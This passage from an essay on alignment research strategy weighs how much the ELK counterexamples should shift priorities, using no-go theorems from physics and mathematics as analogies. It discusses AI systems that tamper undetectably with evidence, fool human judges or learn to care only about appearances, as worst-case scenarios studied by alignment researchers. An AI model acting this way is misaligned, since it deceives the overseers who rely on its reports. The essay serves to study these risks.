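A barrier with explicit assumptions can help identify what would have to change for a strategy to work, which a failed search alone doesn't do. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, analyzes physicists' proofs that some goal is impossible. Each proof derives a contradiction between the goal and a set of other elements: physical assumptions, the mathematics that represents them, the framework of the proof and sometimes accepted background facts. The goal or at least one other element must be given up, but logic doesn't determine which. Physicists have often given up the goal, since it is the one thing that nobody has established yet. Dardashti argues that this is premature if any other element is weakly supported, and that no-go theorems are best understood at first as "go theorems", which show ways to continue.

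His main example concerns symmetries, changes that leave the laws of physics the same. External symmetries, such as moving or rotating an entire experiment, act on space and time. Internal symmetries exchange kinds of particles, such as protons and neutrons. In the 1960s, physicists wanted to combine the two in a single structure where they affect each other. One reason was that an internal symmetry independent of the external ones requires protons and neutrons to have exactly the same mass, which they don't. They also hoped the combination would put particles with different spins into one family.

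A series of proofs beginning in 1964 suggested that the two kinds of symmetry could not be combined. The last, by Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula in 1967, listed five conditions under which neither kind can affect the other. Their proof ended nearly all attempts to combine the two.

Within seven years, three groups had combined them anyway. A group in Moscow apparently wanted to explain why certain interactions differ from their mirror images, one in Kharkov was trying to describe the neutrino, and the third was extending an idea from string theory. None of their first papers mentioned Coleman and Mandula. Besides its five stated conditions, the theorem had assumed that a Lie algebra represents the symmetries. A Lie algebra describes how the result of two small transformations depends on their order, using differences of the form *ab* − *ba*. The new symmetries, now called supersymmetries,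 also use sums of the form *ab* + *ba*. Mathematicians had introduced suitable structures, called graded Lie algebras, in the mid-1950s.

The theorem remains correct for ordinary Lie algebras, and whether supersymmetry exists in nature is a separate question. But physicists had abandoned the goal when they could have changed the mathematics. Dardashti thinks the mathematics deserves particular attention because experiments provide so little evidence about which mathematical structure is right, and nobody can work through all the possible ones.

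The ELK counterexamples have similar parts:

| Element | Coleman and Mandula | ELK counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Symmetries of both kinds that affect each other | Honest answers in every plausible world |
| Assumptions about the world | For example, that any two particles scatter at almost all energies | A huge gap between the predictor's concepts and human ones; tampering that leaves no trace |
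| Mathematics | Lie algebras | Inference in Bayes nets, with honesty as translation from one net to another |
| Framework | A theory of how particles scatter | Training a reporter on the predictor's internal computation |
| Background requirement | None in the main argument | Competitiveness |

Mechanistic anomaly detection is an example of leaving the framework because it keeps the predictor but gives up translation. Prover–estimator debate changes the task in a similar way, by no longer requiring the honest debater to find the error. People who rely on experiments with current models mostly give up the assumption of a huge gap. People taking any of these approaches accept that the counterexamples are valid where they apply.

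Dardashti also warns that ruling out one goal doesn't rule out a weaker one. Bell's theorem implies that no theory in which influences travel only locally can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics, but a classical computer can still simulate those predictions. Similarly, a proof that no ELK reporter is honest in every plausible world wouldn't rule out a reporter that catches tampering in the systems people actually build.

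### How other long failures ended

By 1545, Italian mathematicians had found formulas for solving equations of degree three and four using only arithmetic and roots. For more than 250 years, people looked for a similar formula for the general equation of degree five. Around 1770, Lagrange explained why the known methods failed. For degree four, these methods produce a helper equation of degree three, which is easier to solve, but for degree five the helper equation has degree six. Lagrange's explanation resembles an informal barrier because it accounted for the existing failures without ruling out every new method. Ruffini published a proof in 1799 that no such formula exists, but it had a gap, and Abel gave the first complete proof in 1824.

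The long failure to solve the general quintic using arithmetic and roots did reflect an impossibility, but the proof covers only formulas of that kind. In 1858 Hermite found a formula that uses other functions. Numerical methods also solve quintics to any desired accuracy, so the barrier did not matter to anyone who needed only the numbers.

With the perceptron, people inferred too much from a correct theorem. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on networks with one layer of adjustable weights. A small example is "exclusive or", which should output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights *a* and *b* and threshold *c*, this requires:

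- *c* ≥ 0, since two zeros must give 0
- *a* > *c* and *b* > *c*, since either input alone must give 1
- *a* + *b* ≤ *c*, since both inputs together must give 0.

The second line implies that *a* + *b* is greater than 2*c*, which is at least *c*, so the third line can't hold. But one extra unit fixes this. If the unit outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, the network can subtract twice the unit's output from the sum of the inputs and compare the result with 0.5.

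Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could do more. They expected that extending their work to many layers would be sterile, but presented this as an intuition that others should test. Many readers took the book as a case against neural networks in general, although historians disagree about how much it contributed to the field's decline. In the 1980s, researchers showed that networks with several layers could learn useful things, and today's language models have many layers. In the formula's terms, the theorem covered a family with a modest share of the hope, and readers reacted as if the share had been close to 1.

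The sensitivity conjecture had a long record of failed proof attempts but no barrier. It concerns functions that take a string of bits and output one bit. A function's sensitivity is the largest number of bits in any input that would each change the output if flipped alone. Its block sensitivity is the largest number of non-overlapping groups of bits in any input that would each change the output if the whole group were flipped. In 1992, Nisan and Szegedy asked whether block sensitivity is always at most some fixed power of sensitivity, and for 27 years nobody could prove that it is.

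Researchers knew from the start that the answer would follow if they could prove that any selection of more than half the corners of an *n*-dimensional cube includes a corner with many selected neighbors. In 2019, Hao Huang proved in about two pages that some selected corner has at least √*n* of them. He put plus and minus signs on the cube's edges so that the matrix describing them, multiplied by itself, equals *n* times the identity matrix. Half of this matrix's eigenvalues are √*n*. By a standard theorem, the part of the matrix for any selection of more than half the corners then has an eigenvalue of at least √*n*, which is possible only if some selected corner has at least √*n* selected neighbors. The proof used textbook methods, and earlier attempts had failed because nobody had thought of those signs.

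We can't tell from these four cases how often long failures end in success. People retell them because their endings are instructive, and leave out open problems, which have no ending yet. Dardashti lists several other theorems that physicists circumvented, including one from 1981 against simulating certain particles on a grid, which physicists got around in the 1990s by giving the grid an extra dimension. He selected these to illustrate his analysis, and acknowledges that one could also argue from the historical record alone. Arguing that way would be risky. If physicists circumvented 10 of 100 no-go theorems, and historians wrote about all 10 but only 2 of the others, a reader would think that physicists circumvent 83% of such theorems.

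The cases are more useful as examples of specific mistakes. Before drawing a strong conclusion from the ELK counterexamples, one can check whether a small extension avoids them, as adding a second layer overcame limits of the single-layer perceptron. One can also check whether they rely on an unstated mathematical assumption, as Coleman and Mandula relied on symmetries forming an ordinary Lie algebra.

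### Belief and priority

How much an informal barrier should affect research priorities also depends on why people consider the worst case. Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* separates the reasons for doing so, and each calls for a different reply to the complaint that a scenario is far-fetched. If the concern is an adversary, one can reply that its search will find exactly these unusual actions. If the concern is that bad models are common, the two sides should argue about how common they are. Researchers who want a general solution can agree that the scenario is unlikely and work on it anyway. A commenter on the post adds that the worst case is often far easier to think about than a realistic one.

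Mary Phuong suggested reducing the list to two questions: when to believe that things will go badly, and when to focus on worlds where they do. A barrier under the worst-case standard mostly concerns the second question. It may show that researchers can't cover every world, but not that the uncovered worlds are likely.

Shlegeris gives two more reasons that affect priorities. One is that many unlikely failures add up. If a plan can fail in 100 independent ways, each with a 1% chance, it succeeds about 37% of the time. The other is that effort may matter most where success is uncertain. Suppose the chance of success, *p*, follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve as researchers make more progress relative to the problem's difficulty. The benefit of a little more progress is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50%. A barrier that lowers the chance from 50% to 29% reduces this benefit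 by about 18%, while one that lowers it from 80% to 62% increases the benefit by almost half. The model assumes that more progress always helps, so it doesn't apply to a goal that may be impossible.

Christiano has the strongest reason to continue after a barrier, since he counts an explained failure as a success. Lagrange's analysis of the quintic was valuable in this way because it gave later mathematicians something to prove. But a list of failed strategies doesn't explain why they failed. Christiano also wanted theoretical and empirical work to proceed in parallel, because in *My research methodology* he gave perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter.

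Demski instead values the game because it clarifies confused concepts. A counterexample can expose an ambiguity even if the world it describes will never exist. ARC's discussion of what it means for a model to "know" something is an example, since the breaker can't win without saying what the model knew. This benefit doesn't depend on whether ELK has a solution, but it declines if new rounds keep exposing the same ambiguity. Builders could also defend weaker claims, for example that a strategy works in 90% of plausible cases, and breakers would then have to argue about how often it fails.

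Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that many alignment plans miss the hard part of the problem, which he expects to appear when an AI's abilities generalize much further than its alignment. If he is right, getting past a barrier may matter little, because researchers could solve the part they chose and still fail. ARC's recent plans partly support this worry because they postpone the problem of telling a good world from one that merely looks good. But ARC chose ELK and the worst-case standard to avoid relying on methods that stop working as models become more capable. Soares's objection is a reason to ask what a solution to ELK would leave unsolved, but it doesn't make a solution less likely to exist.

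Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, doubts that safety requires a judge that nothing can fool. The SmartVault is dangerous because its planner searches for the footage people will rate highest. A system that cared about the diamond itself would have no reason to look for misleading footage, much as a person who wants a healthy child doesn't look for ways to be deceived about the child's health. If developers could train such a system, a barrier to building reporters that can't be fooled would matter much less. But they would need a way to tell whether training had worked, because a system that had learned to care about appearances could behave the same way in every case they checked. Developers who still chose a planner that searches for highly rated footage, because it performs better, would also still need a reporter.

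Other researchers expect ordinary training to generalize well, and think the game discards its most promising options too early. When a breaker shows that simple training *could* produce a model that predicts its human evaluators, they would study which data, starting points and training settings make this happen. Some evidence supports them, such as the OpenAI experiments in which larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. Shlegeris's distinction also helps their case, because training isn't an adversary, so how often it produces bad reporters matters more than whether it can. But that frequency could change as models become more capable, and people would have trouble noticing this on questions they can't check. The breaker's counterexamples can't settle the disagreement, because they don't show how often training produces bad reporters.

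### When to change course

Researchers need much less confidence in a barrier to switch to a different family than to give up on ELK. In the example with *p* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.6, the family initially has a 30% chance of containing a solution, and there is a 20% chance that only other families contain one. If a barrier is 70% likely to be sound, the first chance falls to 9% and the second rises to 26%. If searching is equally easy everywhere, researchers who would have started with the family should now start elsewhere, although the overall chance of a solution is still 35%. The two chances would be equal if the barrier were only about 26% likely to be sound.

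Christiano himself was slower to move to a different family of approaches. He recounts in the comments on *My research methodology* that people were already discussing a hard case for iterated amplification in 2016, which was translating between two languages with the help of people who know only one. At the time he thought the learning could take place inside the amplified system, and until mid-2017 he found it plausible that something like amplification would work without many big changes. By early 2018 he believed it needed fundamentally new ingredients. He explained that he hadn't been sure exactly what safety required, and that there were too many possible problems to give each one the attention it deserved. Even in 2021, he didn't consider it obvious that the approach couldn't work. Researchers can move on despite that much doubt, because they can return to a family of approaches if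 someone finds a flaw in the argument against it.

Changing an assumption makes more sense when several families of approaches fail for the same reason. Christiano first examines the failure stories in more detail. If they are inconsistent or contradict something he knows about the world, he may add an assumption that he thinks makes alignment possible and discard the stories that violate it. For ELK, the obvious candidates are a limit on how much harder translation is than simulation, and more resources for honest systems. People should be able to measure such an assumption or bring it about, because otherwise it rules out the counterexample only on paper.

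A strategy that needs an extra assumption may still be an improvement. According to *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, ARC would at least like to maximize the number of pessimistic assumptions that must hold for a strategy to fail. If a strategy fails only when three independent assumptions hold, each with a probability of 50%, it fails one time in eight. But the assumptions behind the ELK counterexamples are probably not independent, since a predictor with very alien concepts might be hard to translate, hard to inspect and good at undetectable tampering. If one such fact made all three assumptions true, the strategy could fail half the time.

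Researchers deciding whether to stop work on an agenda need to compare it with other work. A 10% chance of a solution worth 100 units is better than a 50% chance of one worth 15, so a low probability of success isn't enough reason to stop. They have good reason to stop when the remaining families of strategies are unlikely to work, nobody would accept the assumptions that could make the others work, and further failures wouldn't teach them anything. An argument that covers every competitive strategy would bring ELK close to this point, but only for people who insist that a solution be competitive and work in the worst case.

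These decisions are easier if people write down in advance how much of their probability of success they assign to each family of approaches, and what they would expect to see if they were wrong. ARC published an overall probability for ELK and a forecast for the first year, but no full breakdown by family, so nobody can calculate how far its counterexamples should have lowered the original 50%.
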